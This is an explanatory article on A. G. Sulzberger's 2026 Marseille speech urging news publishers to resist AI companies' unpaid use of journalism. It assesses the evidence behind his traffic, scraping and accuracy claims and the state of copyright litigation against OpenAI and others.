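# A. G. Sulzberger's June 2026 playbook for news publishers facing AI companies

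## What did Sulzberger tell publishers to do?

On 1 June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, gave the opening keynote at the World News Media Congress in Marseille, a yearly gathering of news executives from around the world. He spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) and accused the companies behind products such as ChatGPT of taking journalism without permission or payment. He made eight recommendations to publishers, four on defending their work and four on making their organisations more resilient. "Playbook" is a convenient name for these recommendations, though Sulzberger did not use it in Marseille.

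Sulzberger called the speech "AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square". The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, republished the full text under a more combative headline, *A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*.

### The speaker and the room

Sulzberger also chairs the New York Times Company. According to the Reuters Institute's 2024 profile and interview, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, he is the sixth member of his family to serve as publisher since Adolph Ochs bought the paper in 1896. He started as a reporter at local papers in Rhode Island and Oregon, then reported for the Times in New York and Kansas City. In 2014 he wrote the Innovation Report, a hundred-page internal document warning that the paper was good at journalism but falling behind at getting it to readers online.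 He succeeded his father in 2018. The company had about 13.35 million subscribers at the end of the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains*, so his advice comes from a publisher that has already moved from print to digital subscriptions.

The World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), a trade body, organizes the congress. WAN-IFRA (2025) says its members are 3,000 publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs, plus 60 publishers' associations representing 18,000 publications in 120 countries. The first congress met in 1948, and the Marseille congress, from 1 to 3 June, was the 77th. CMA Media, the media arm of the shipping group CMA CGM and owner of the Marseille daily La Provence, co-hosted it.

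The Media Leader's *New York Times publisher warns journalism faces its 'Napster moment'* puts the audience at more than 1,300 delegates from 60 countries, a record for the event; the outlet's French edition was an official media partner. Twipe's *From Marseille with Conviction* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software to publishers, gives a figure of 1,100. Most of the delegates ran or worked for news organisations, which explains why the speech ends with instructions. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission and Catherine Pégard, France's culture minister, spoke at the same opening ceremony. The programme that GXpress' *Congress* (2026) printed in May scheduled Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, to appear on stage two days later. The speech drew loud applause, according to the AFP report in The Jakarta Post's *New York Times publisher slams AI companies'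 'brazen theft' from news outlets* (2026).

### How AI products use news

AI companies use news articles at two stages. The first is training, when a company builds a model by having it learn patterns from very large collections of text, including news articles. Training happens before anyone outside the company uses the model.

Retrieval happens after training, each time a user asks a question that needs fresh information. If someone asks a chatbot what a parliament decided this morning, the product searches the web, fetches several current articles, and composes an answer from them, with or without links to the originals. Sulzberger objected to both training and retrieval. He said the taking happens "not just once during the training process, but countless times every single day".

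A publisher could lose the argument about training in court and still win the one about retrieval. American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, which judges apply by weighing four factors. On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the Times's case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

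Both uses depend on scraping, the automated copying of web pages by software called a bot or crawler. A site can tell bots to stay out, or it can put its articles behind a paywall. Neither measure stops a company willing to ignore it, and Sulzberger accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of openly doing so.

A publisher can also sell AI companies access to its work. In a licensing deal, the company pays for permission to use the work, usually all of it. Under pay-per-use, which Sulzberger called micropayments, the company pays a small sum each time its system fetches or uses an article. He doubted that either would make up for the readers and revenue publishers lose to AI products.

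Before those losses, search engines also used publishers' pages, but they sent readers back in return, in visits the trade calls referral traffic. Someone who searched for a topic on Google would click a link to Le Monde or the Financial Times and read the story there. Google kept most of the advertising money, but the publisher could show the visitor advertisements or sell them a subscription. Sulzberger described this as a real but skewed exchange. When a search engine or chatbot answers the question itself, the user has much less reason to click, and the publisher gets little or nothing in return.

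### The argument

Sulzberger said an AI model requires talent, computing power, energy, and what technology companies call "data", which includes a great deal of copyrighted work. He argued that the companies pay for the engineers, chips and electricity, often lavishly, but take the journalism without consent. They then use it to build products that answer readers' questions in the publisher's place, so the publisher loses the audience and income that paid for the reporting. If this continues, there will be fewer reporters, and AI products will have less new information to draw on.

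He had tried out a shorter version at Stanford's business school in January 2026, a visit that The Stanford Daily covered in *NYT publisher and chairman warns against 'anti-press push', talks AI* (2026). In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published, Sulzberger listed only three ingredients, because he counted chips, data centres and electricity as one. Both times, he compared taking articles with taking chips from Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI.

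Unlike a stolen chip, a copied article is still on the publisher's site, where readers can pay for it, so the comparison alone doesn't show harm on the same scale. For that, Sulzberger also needs the claim that AI products take readers away from the sites they copy. Without it, he has only a fairness argument, that AI companies should pay publishers because they pay everyone else. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that journalism is in danger.

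He also answered the reasons AI companies give for not paying. Some say they take only facts, which nobody owns. He replied that a chatbot can supply those facts only because the company copied whole articles, including their wording and style. Some complain that deals are slow and expensive, and he replied that data centres and power plants take much longer and cost much more. Others warn that America will lose to China if its companies have to pay. He thought America would weaken itself by giving up the property rights its creative industries depend on.

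Sulzberger was least cautious about fair use. He told the congress that the doctrine does not allow copying that substitutes for the original, and that AI companies were violating "settled law". But the law was less settled than he said. Rijo reported on 2 November, five months after the speech, that the judge in the Times's own case against OpenAI had not yet ruled on the question.

Sulzberger's urgency came partly from regret. When news first moved online, he said, many publishers, including the Times for a while, accepted Silicon Valley's claim that information wants to be free. Publishers are smaller and weaker now, and the technology companies are larger, so he did not think publishers could withstand the same mistake again.

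### The eight recommendations

Sulzberger introduced the recommendations as "a few ideas" and expected his audience to come up with better ones. The first four are about defending against AI companies.

1. Stand up for your rights. Publishers should insist that AI companies respect their intellectual property, and push back when they do not. This takes courage and sometimes money, Sulzberger conceded, but publishers who quietly put up with the taking will in the end be unable to carry on.
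2. Deal carefully. Licensing work to an AI company is reasonable, provided the publisher thinks about whether the deal is viable over the long term. Before signing, it should ask whether the payment comes anywhere near fair value and whether it keeps a real say in how the company uses its work.
3. Push your legislators. The industry should agree on a short list of demands. Sulzberger proposed strong intellectual property protection, rules that make bots identify themselves and limit scraping without permission, disclosure of when and how AI companies use news, and legal responsibility for defamatory material that their products generate.
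4. Join together. Publishers should be active in their trade associations, sign amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court) and ally themselves with other creative industries. He suggested studying how the music business got through Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy songs for nothing.

The other four are about the publisher's own organisation.

1. Use AI the right way. Newsrooms should write thoughtful standards for responsible use, and then be aggressive in applying the technology to their journalism and their business.
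2. Be a destination first. A publisher still has to meet new readers on other companies' platforms, but it should teach them that coming to it directly is better.
3. Focus on original reporting, meaning journalism that adds new information to the public record. Clickbait, aggregation and hot takes, which many publishers produced to please search and social media algorithms, will pay even worse than before.
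4. Explain why journalism matters. AI companies promote the benefits of their work loudly, so publishers must make the public case for reporting and show how those companies are putting it at risk.

Sulzberger told publishers what to do but gave little detail on how to do it. He named no price for an article and no order of priority for a publisher that cannot do everything. He complained at length about scraping but did not tell publishers to block bots by technical means; the limits he asked for would come from lawmakers. One of his legislative demands, liability for defamation, differs somewhat from the rest because it concerns what a chatbot tells its users, whether or not anyone copied an article. Henriksson, WAN-IFRA's research editor, left it out of the short summary in *NYT's Sulzberger condemns AI giants for 'brazen theft of intellectual property'*.

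A publisher can do only some of this alone. A regional daily can turn down a poor licensing offer or write its own rules for using AI, but it cannot change copyright law by itself and probably cannot pay for a lawsuit. Sulzberger said the Times's litigation had cost over $20 million in two and a half years, and that most news organisations lack the resources to go to court. Joining together therefore matters more for smaller publishers than its place at the end of the defensive list suggests, because it is the only realistic way for them to do much of what comes before it.

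The advice on resilience applies even if the defence fails. Three weeks after the speech, a journalist asked Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, what the company would do if it lost in court. She replied that it had worked for years "to build resilience" to changes in technology, according to Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026).

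Sulzberger held some of these views before the speech. In the 2024 interview with the Reuters Institute, he said the industry must not lose its right to be paid for its work or its right to a direct relationship with its readers. His advice to be a destination first also corrects an earlier mistake of his. When asked in the same interview about the mistakes in the Innovation Report, he said the biggest was probably swinging too far towards social media.

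### Where Sulzberger stands

Sulzberger is an interested party, because the Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 and later sued Perplexity. A victory would strengthen the paper's position in every future negotiation over its archive, and a publisher that follows his advice to sign amicus briefs might well sign one for the Times. OpenAI has accused the paper of chasing "an undeserved payday". This interest does not make his argument wrong, and other publishers would also gain if the Times won, but it gave him reason to present the law in its most favourable light.

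The Times is suing some AI companies while licensing its work to Amazon, a deal noted in *New York Times publisher slams AI companies' 'brazen theft' from news outlets*, Ground News' aggregated summary of coverage of the speech. This is consistent with what Sulzberger recommended, since his complaint is about consent and price. But few publishers can choose as freely between suing and licensing. The Times spent more than $2 billion on its journalism in 2025, by Sulzberger's count, and published nearly half a million pieces of work, including photographs, videos and podcasts. He acknowledged that many smaller organisations have had no offer from an AI company.

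Sulzberger expected technology leaders to call him anti-AI and denied it in advance, as he had at Stanford. He said he believed AI could do a great deal of good and did not regard it or the companies that control it as inherently bad. He objected to the choices those companies were making. His own staff use AI in reporting, editing, distribution and sales, with people making the decisions.

An example Sulzberger gave the Reuters Institute in 2024 shows the kind of use he has in mind. Times journalists wanted to trace a Chinese spy balloon back to its launch site, so they uploaded tens of thousands of satellite images and trained an AI system to spot the balloon by its reflection on the Pacific. Journalists reviewed the images the system flagged before the paper published anything.

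## Does the evidence in the speech hold up?

Sulzberger's warning rests on the claim that AI products take readers away from the sites they copy. He supported it with figures on traffic, scraping and accuracy, mostly without naming their sources. Several trace back to Cloudflare and TollBit. Cloudflare, whose network covers more than 20% of web domains according to PPC Land, sells tools for blocking bots or charging them. TollBit runs a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for access to their pages. Both companies benefit when publishers worry about scraping, but they also see server traffic that few others can, so their figures still deserve attention.

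### Getting a click from Google

Sulzberger said that getting a Google user to click a link is ten times harder than it was a decade ago, and credited "industry research". The probable source is Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), a blog post announcing that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. The post said it had become almost ten times harder, but did not explain how the figure was calculated.

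The number seems to come from a ratio that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, often quotes. In The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince sees trouble ahead for the open web*, he says that ten years ago Google sent a site one visitor for every two pages it crawled. The ratio later rose to six pages per visitor, and then to 18. In November 2025 he put it at 20, according to Fortune (2025). The rise from two to 18 is ninefold, which would explain the "almost".

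This ratio worsens whenever Google crawls more pages, even if the number of visits stays the same, so it doesn't measure how often people click. TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the second quarter of 2025 reports that Google's crawling of TollBit's client sites rose by 34.8% after October 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Every 100 crawls brought those sites 454 visits in the second quarter of 2024 and 312 a year later, a drop of 31%. But among sites that had joined TollBit before July 2024, visits from Google fell by only about 9% over roughly the same period. The samples may not match exactly, but heavier crawling seems to account for most of the drop in the ratio.

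The two companies' ratios also differ by a factor of more than fifty. TollBit's clients got about three visits from Google per crawl in 2025, while Prince's ratio means one visit per 18 crawls. News sites may well do better than the average website, but with a gap that large, neither ratio is safe to quote as a general fact about Google.

A July 2025 Pew Research Center study, which the investor Tunguz summarised on his blog, measured how often people clicked search results. They did so 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. Only 1% clicked a link inside the summary. The summaries may not account for all of that drop of nearly half, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. Sulzberger was right that clicks are harder to get, but "10 times" is far more than the click data support.

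### Referrals from chatbots

Sulzberger also said that competing AI models refer readers at a rate 96% below Google search. TollBit calculated this figure for the last quarter of 2024 in the first issue of its *State of the Bots*. Business Today (2025) put the sample at 160 websites. Chatbots sent publishers 0.33 visits for every 100 pages they scraped to answer a question. TollBit found that this was 96% below the average click-through rate for the top ten results of a Google search, which was 8.63%. For AI search engines, which display links more prominently, the gap was 91%.

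Google's rate is the share of displayed links that people click, while the chatbots' rate is clicks per page fetched. A chatbot may fetch several pages for one answer and link to only some of them, so its rate would look low even if users clicked every link they saw. But TollBit could not count scrapes by disguised bots, and including them would lower the chatbots' rate further. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the exact 96% figure is unreliable.

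The broad finding is solid, though, because simpler measures also support it. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that AI applications supplied 0.12% of referral traffic to the company's clients in the last quarter of 2025, while Google supplied 80.5%. Chartbeat, which measures audiences for news sites, found that Google sent 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* also found that AI platforms together referred much less traffic than search engines.

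Newer data look no better for publishers. The click-through rate from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth, Digiday reported. Publishers with licensing deals had higher rates, but theirs fell further, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. In the first half of 2026, AI applications supplied 0.05% of external referrals to European sites and 0.16% to North American ones, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

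A publisher still can't work out from a low referral rate how many readers it has lost. Referral counts don't separate people who might otherwise have read a newspaper, such as someone asking a chatbot what parliament decided this morning, from people who wouldn't have, such as someone asking it to fix a spreadsheet.

There is also some evidence that AI products bring publishers readers whom these counts miss. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who told AI crawlers to stay away lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reported. The drop appeared in a panel that tracks people's browsing, so it wasn't only a decline in bot visits. If chatbots only took readers away, blocking their crawlers should not have reduced traffic.

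### How far newspaper traffic has fallen

Sulzberger correctly cited a drop in traffic of more than 45% from the Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual report by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. The figure is the average fall in monthly pageviews over four years at the 100 largest newspapers whose websites the analytics company Comscore tracked. Pageviews grew at only 11 of them. Sulzberger added that the fall came "as the AI race intensified", which could lead listeners to blame AI for all of it.

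The dates make that implausible. The four years began in 2021, when the pandemic was still driving people to the news. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, so for more than half the period, most people searching Google saw no AI summary. The Medill researchers thought AI in search had already hurt product reviews and "evergreen" articles, which stay useful for months or years. They also mentioned competition from social media creators, who are a news source for nearly a third of the Chicago news consumers they polled.

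Data from Chartbeat, which Sulzberger did not cite, support his case better. Google referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. The data cover many more sites, count only visits from Google, and come from the period when AI summaries were spreading. They don't prove that the summaries caused the drop, since Google also changes how it ranks pages and some people have moved their searches elsewhere. But the drop is much harder to explain without AI than a four-year fall in total pageviews is.

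Comparisons of news traffic depend heavily on the starting month. Press Gazette found that the ten biggest US news sites had 32% fewer visits in July 2026 than in July 2024, but only 18% fewer than in July 2023. July 2024 was an unusually eventful month for American news, in which a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden dropped out of the presidential race.

| Measured by | Sites | Period | Change |
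| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local News Initiative | 100 large US newspapers | Four years to 2025 | Pageviews down more than 45% on average |
| Chartbeat | More than 2,500 sites | Year to November 2025 | Google referrals down 33% |
| TollBit | Clients that joined before July 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Google visits down 9% |
| Cloudflare | News sites | January to April 2025 | Google referrals down 15% |
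| Press Gazette | Ten biggest US news sites | Year to July 2026 | Visits down 15% |

Every measure shows a decline, but the size of the decline varies too much for any one measure to represent the industry. There are also large differences between publishers that these measures don't show. The New York Times had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, up 0.48% from three years earlier, so Sulzberger's own paper has so far avoided the collapse he described. Substack, which hosts newsletters by independent writers, grew by 179%.

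### Scraping against publishers' instructions

Sulzberger said that about 30% of AI bot scrapes violate explicit restrictions, "including content protected behind paywalls". The figure comes from TollBit, covers the last quarter of 2025, and counts scrapes that violated robots.txt, a file where a website lists which bots it wants to keep out and which pages they should avoid. The file is only a request, so Sulzberger's comparison with toys "locked up safely in the house" doesn't fit most of these cases.

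TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a violation, but some of the companies say the rule doesn't apply to them. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not cover ChatGPT-User, the bot that loads a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, because a person started the request. Perplexity says the same of its equivalent, while Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt. In December 2025, towards the end of the quarter that Sulzberger's figure covers, OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would comply, according to PPC Land. Digiday reported that 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes that quarter took content from sites that had blocked it.

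People disagree about whether a chatbot acting for a user is more like a person with a browser or a crawler collecting pages. The publisher's position is the same either way, because it barred a named bot from its site and the bot took the article anyway.

The rate also rose quickly, from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit. Part of the rise could come from more publishers adding bots to their files, since requests count as violations only where a file prohibits them. For the first half of 2026, TollBit put the share at about 15% in Europe, but only for bots that fetch pages in response to a question, so this does not show that behaviour improved. TollBit also reported that bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as a North American site's, and scraped European sites more heavily, but Cloudflare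 and the bot-blocking company DataDome did not find the same regional gap in scraping.

All these figures leave out bots that hide their identity. In the second half of 2024, one of TollBit's clients recorded 545 scrapes by Perplexity's declared bot and 10,382 visits from Perplexity's users. TollBit thought the most likely explanation for the gap was that Perplexity had also fetched pages under another name, although a single scrape can serve more than one answer. The gap supports Sulzberger's accusation against Perplexity better than the 30% figure does.

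Separate evidence supports Sulzberger's remark about paywalls. TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions to commercial scraping services and ran them against 30 publishers' sites, some with paywalls and some without. Some of the services retrieved complete paywalled articles. They consistently got past paywalls that send the whole article to the browser and then hide it. In the three cases where they failed completely, the publisher's server had withheld the text until it confirmed that the reader had access. The test shows that many paywalls are easy to bypass, but not how often AI companies bypass them, because the scraping services were working for TollBit.

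### Training data and credit

The claim that news publishers own five of the top ten training sites most likely comes from an April 2023 Washington Post analysis. It ranked the websites in C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages gathered in 2019, by how much text each contributed. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost were in the top ten.

The count is right, but it describes an old dataset. Google used C4 to train T5, and Meta used it for the first version of Llama, neither of which is among today's popular models. The ranking also makes news look more dominant than it was. C4 drew on about 15 million websites, and the Times, the highest-ranked news site, supplied less than a tenth of 1% of the text. A small share can still be valuable if the writing is unusually good, as Sulzberger argued, but a ranking by volume isn't evidence of that. Current models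 may depend on news more or less than models trained on C4 did. Most AI companies don't disclose what they train on, which was one of Sulzberger's complaints.

The claim about credit is harder to assess. Sulzberger said "one study" found that just 1% of OpenAI's responses credited the news organisations that had unearthed the information. He gave no author, date or method, and the result could depend heavily on all three. A chatbot can link to pages it finds in a web search, but it has no page to link to when it answers from its training. Citing the page an answer came from is also different from crediting the outlet that broke the story. If a chatbot links to one newspaper's rewrite of another's investigation, it has cited its source without crediting the newspaper that did the reporting. The 1% figure may be accurate for the test that produced it, but publishers shouldn't repeat it without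 knowing how the study was done.

### Accuracy

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published its study of AI assistants with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

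Sulzberger told the congress that the assistants "significantly misrepresented the news" in nearly half of all answers. The broadcasters described their results in similar terms, but many of the failures were about sourcing. Attribution was missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is fairer to quote when criticizing chatbots for getting facts wrong, and it is bad enough for a product that people use to follow the news.

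Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, so the average is a poor guide to any single product. It is also a poor guide to current models, because the journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, a year before the speech, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. The share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier test by the BBC alone, published in February 2025, to 37% on the BBC's questions in the larger study.

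### How much of the web AI has written

Sulzberger said that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, estimates that AI already generates a majority of online content. The estimate almost certainly comes from a 2024 study of translation, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, by Brian Thompson and colleagues, a group that included Amazon Web Services employees.

The researchers gathered billions of sentences from the web that had a translation in at least one other language, and grouped each sentence with its translations. 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. These sentences tended to be low quality, and the researchers concluded that machines had probably translated many of them.

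The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, but press reports turned it into a claim that AI had generated 57% of the web. The sample excluded the many pages that exist only in English. Machine translation was also common long before ChatGPT, and a person had often written the original text. AI may now write most of what appears online, but this paper is not evidence of that. The claim is the clearest error in the speech, and it is awkward because it appears in a passage about misinformation.

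### What happened before AI

Sulzberger was more careful about the history. He said the United States had lost more than 3,000 newspapers over two decades and that the industry was already struggling when AI arrived. Medill's 2025 report supports his figure, with a count of close to 3,500 newspapers that had stopped printing since 2005. He also said another paper closes every three days. Fortune (2025) reported 136 closures in the year before October 2025, a slightly faster rate.

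Sulzberger's claim that the country has lost 75% of its journalists is less well supported, though he did attribute it to "some estimates". It may come from the Medill report, which found that newspaper jobs had fallen by more than 75% since 2005, but that figure includes printers, delivery staff and advertising sales staff as well as reporters. It may instead come from a 2025 index by the media database company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News, which found that the number of local journalists relative to population had fallen by about 75% since 2002. Neither figure covers all American journalists, many of whom work in broadcasting or for national websites.

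Chatbots did not cause most of this decline. Combined newspaper circulation fell from around 120 million in 2005 to about 38 million in 2025, and advertising income fell by 80% in two decades, by Sulzberger's own figure. Large chains bought local titles and merged them. Gannett folded most of its papers in the Boston suburbs into a single website, and Freedom Communications closed many community weeklies around Los Angeles during the 2010s. Almost 70% of the lost newspapers came from mainly urban counties, which had more newspapers to begin with.

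The decline has since sped up. According to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), nearly three newspapers a week closed in the year covered by Medill's 2026 report, and 238 counties now have no local source of news. In southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch across five counties has essentially no local journalism. The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 that year, the largest increase in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026).

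The people who track closures attribute them mostly to problems older than AI, though the timing also fits AI as a cause. Tim Franklin, who holds Medill's chair in local news, told Poynter that small independent owners face rising newsprint costs and weaker demand for advertising, and often have less access to capital. Zach Metzger, who runs the research, added that many have no plan for who will take over when they die. AI may be making the advertising problem worse by reducing visits to their websites, but it did not raise newsprint costs, and licensing deals would not provide successors for owners.

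### Which parts of the diagnosis to trust

Good evidence supports Sulzberger's claim that AI products take a great deal from publishers and send very few readers back. TollBit's exact percentages can be disputed, but Chartbeat and Cloudflare also found that AI products send far less traffic than search does. There is also good evidence that bots collect pages from sites that have told them to stay out, and that Google is sending publishers fewer visitors. AI summaries are probably an important reason for that decline.

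Sulzberger's weakest claims are that AI generates most online content and that a Google click is ten times harder to get. The first rests on a misreading, and the second mostly measures something else. The 45% fall in newspaper traffic is real, but it reflects the end of the pandemic and other changes in how people find news as well as AI. The accuracy figure was a reasonable summary of products that have since changed.

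The largest gap in his argument is that nothing he cited measures how many readers or how much money a publisher lost because an AI product used its articles. The Pew and Chartbeat data come closest, but they concern Google search, which publishers would find very hard to leave. For standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, the evidence of copying is much stronger than the evidence of lost readers.

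## Can publishers enforce their copyright against AI companies in court?

Sulzberger's first recommendation is that publishers stand up for their rights. They can do this by suing AI companies, and several have got as far as asking a judge to rule in their favour. Only part of the law is as clear as Sulzberger suggested when he called it "settled law". A copy that replaces the original in the market is hard to excuse as fair use, but judges have not agreed on whether AI products replace the articles they copy. The answer may also depend on whether the company copied an article to train a model, repeated passages from it, or retrieved it to answer a question.

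The Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft raises all of these issues. On 4 September 2026, the companies and the publishers suing them asked Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The evidence of lost readers, the weakest part of Sulzberger's speech, matters here because judges have to weigh harm to the market.

### Facts and expression

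Copyright protects how a writer expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. If a newspaper reveals that a mayor gave a contract to her brother's company, anyone may report it a minute later, including rivals who spent nothing on the investigation, but they may not copy the newspaper's paragraphs.

OpenAI relies heavily on the rule that copyright doesn't protect facts. Its lawyers wrote in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that publishers cannot stop ChatGPT from telling people that Gustavo Dudamel is the new music director of the New York Philharmonic, or how long an iPhone battery lasts. Colby Hall, the founding editor of Mediaite, had raised the same objection after Sulzberger's visit to Stanford, asking in Mediaite's *NY Times Publisher* whether facts can belong to anyone. Legally they can't, but Sulzberger made a narrower claim at Stanford. He said the Times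 owned the copyright to its reporting, and it does own the copyright in its articles.

Copyright doesn't protect facts, which is hard on publishers because finding the facts is usually the expensive part of reporting. In 1918 the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival from taking its fresh news, but it relied on unfair competition law instead of copyright. Later courts have narrowed that protection so much that it rarely helps.

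Although copyright doesn't protect facts, publishers can object when an AI answer repeats their wording or follows it very closely. They can also object to the copying itself, because a company that wants only the facts still copies the article to extract them, and copyright law reserves copying to the owner. OpenAI therefore still has to show that this copying was fair use.

A summary that keeps an article's structure and much of its phrasing may infringe copyright, while a plain statement of what happened probably doesn't. OpenAI quotes an April 2025 opinion in which Judge Stein wrote that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, let a group of publishers proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere had copied their expression as well as their facts.

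### The four factors

The four fair use factors are:

1. The purpose of the copying. Judges ask whether it was "transformative", meaning that it added something new or served a different purpose from the original. Making money counts against the copier, but less so if the use is highly transformative.
2. The nature of the work. Published, factual writing gets less protection than fiction.
3. The amount copied, and how important that part was.
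4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The most important precedent for Stein is probably Authors Guild v. Google, which the federal appeals court above him decided in 2015. Google had scanned whole books without permission so people could search them and read short snippets. The court called this fair use because a search tool served a different purpose from a book and the snippets were a poor replacement for one. OpenAI says its products are similar. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times also wants Stein to follow the appeals court and the Supreme Court, and to give less weight to recent California rulings that favoured AI companies.

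### Training

The AI companies' case is strongest on training. OpenAI argues that publishers wrote the articles for people to read, while it used them to teach a model the patterns of language and facts about the world. It describes the articles as factual and some, such as a list of sports results from July 1941, as barely protected by copyright. It may have copied whole articles, but it says the models are designed not to display them.

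On market harm, OpenAI points out that the Times articles at issue are mostly old. More than 95% appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Few people who want today's news would accept a 1978 article instead, so the argument is good for those articles, but it is a weaker response to the complaint that OpenAI used them to build a product that competes with the whole newspaper.

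According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), the publishers argue that AI can flood the market with cheap imitations of news, a theory known as market dilution. They calculated that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, and they cited Prism News, which runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. These figures show that imitation news is cheap to make, but not that anyone cancelled a subscription because of it.

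The publishers also say they have lost licensing fees. David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets rules for AI use of news, said the defendants' own conduct showed that "the content has a market price". He was referring partly to records of Microsoft and OpenAI pricing and exchanging content with each other, which *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes. But a publisher loses a fee only if the AI company needed permission, which the judge has to decide. The appeals court above Judge Stein has counted lost fees where a working licensing market existed, so the publishers' argument gets stronger as AI companies sign more deals.

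Judges in three cases have ruled on AI training, and their decisions show how much the facts matter.

| Case | Date | Material copied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | February 2025 | Summaries from a legal database | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | June 2025 | Books | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |

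Ross had used the legal summaries to build a search tool that competed with the database they came from. The tool was not a generative model, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. The case was still before an appeals court in September 2026, according to *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026).

Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the first two judges to consider the question as diverging, while OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* counts the Anthropic and Meta rulings as two wins for AI training. Both descriptions can be true because Anthropic and Meta each won on training, but the judges disagreed about harm. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup did not think authors could object to competition from new works that copied nothing of theirs. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria thought they could,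 and wrote that developers would generally have to pay for training material. Meta won because the authors suing it offered little evidence of harm. Chhabria also suggested that news might be more exposed to this kind of competition than other writing.

The Times says its case is different from both because those authors didn't show that AI output competed with their books. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the Times has to prove competition. In August 2026 the Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade bodies asked to file a brief against fair use in a pending California case over the Mosaic models, with a hearing set for 30 October.

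How a company obtained text can matter as much as how it used it. Anthropic won on the question of training but still agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated books. News publishers have fewer such claims because most of their articles were on the open web, but the Times says OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million of its articles, published between 1987 and 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial work on language. If the Times can prove that, this may be among its better claims, because it doesn't depend entirely on whether training is transformative.

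### Repeating passages in answers

If ChatGPT gives a user several paragraphs of a Times article, OpenAI can hardly call that transformative, and the user has less reason to read the original. A publisher's legal position is strongest in such cases, but it has difficulty showing that they happen often enough to matter.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated text from the articles at issue word for word. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages identified were 29 and 43 words. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such cases, so word-for-word copying does happen, but it isn't how most people get their news from ChatGPT.

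The publishers' experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public cannot use. OpenAI says they got partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. In the Google case, the authors' experts extracted 16% of a book, and Google still won. These tests may matter for deciding what a model has memorised, but they are poor evidence of lost readers, because no reader would go to that much trouble to avoid a subscription.

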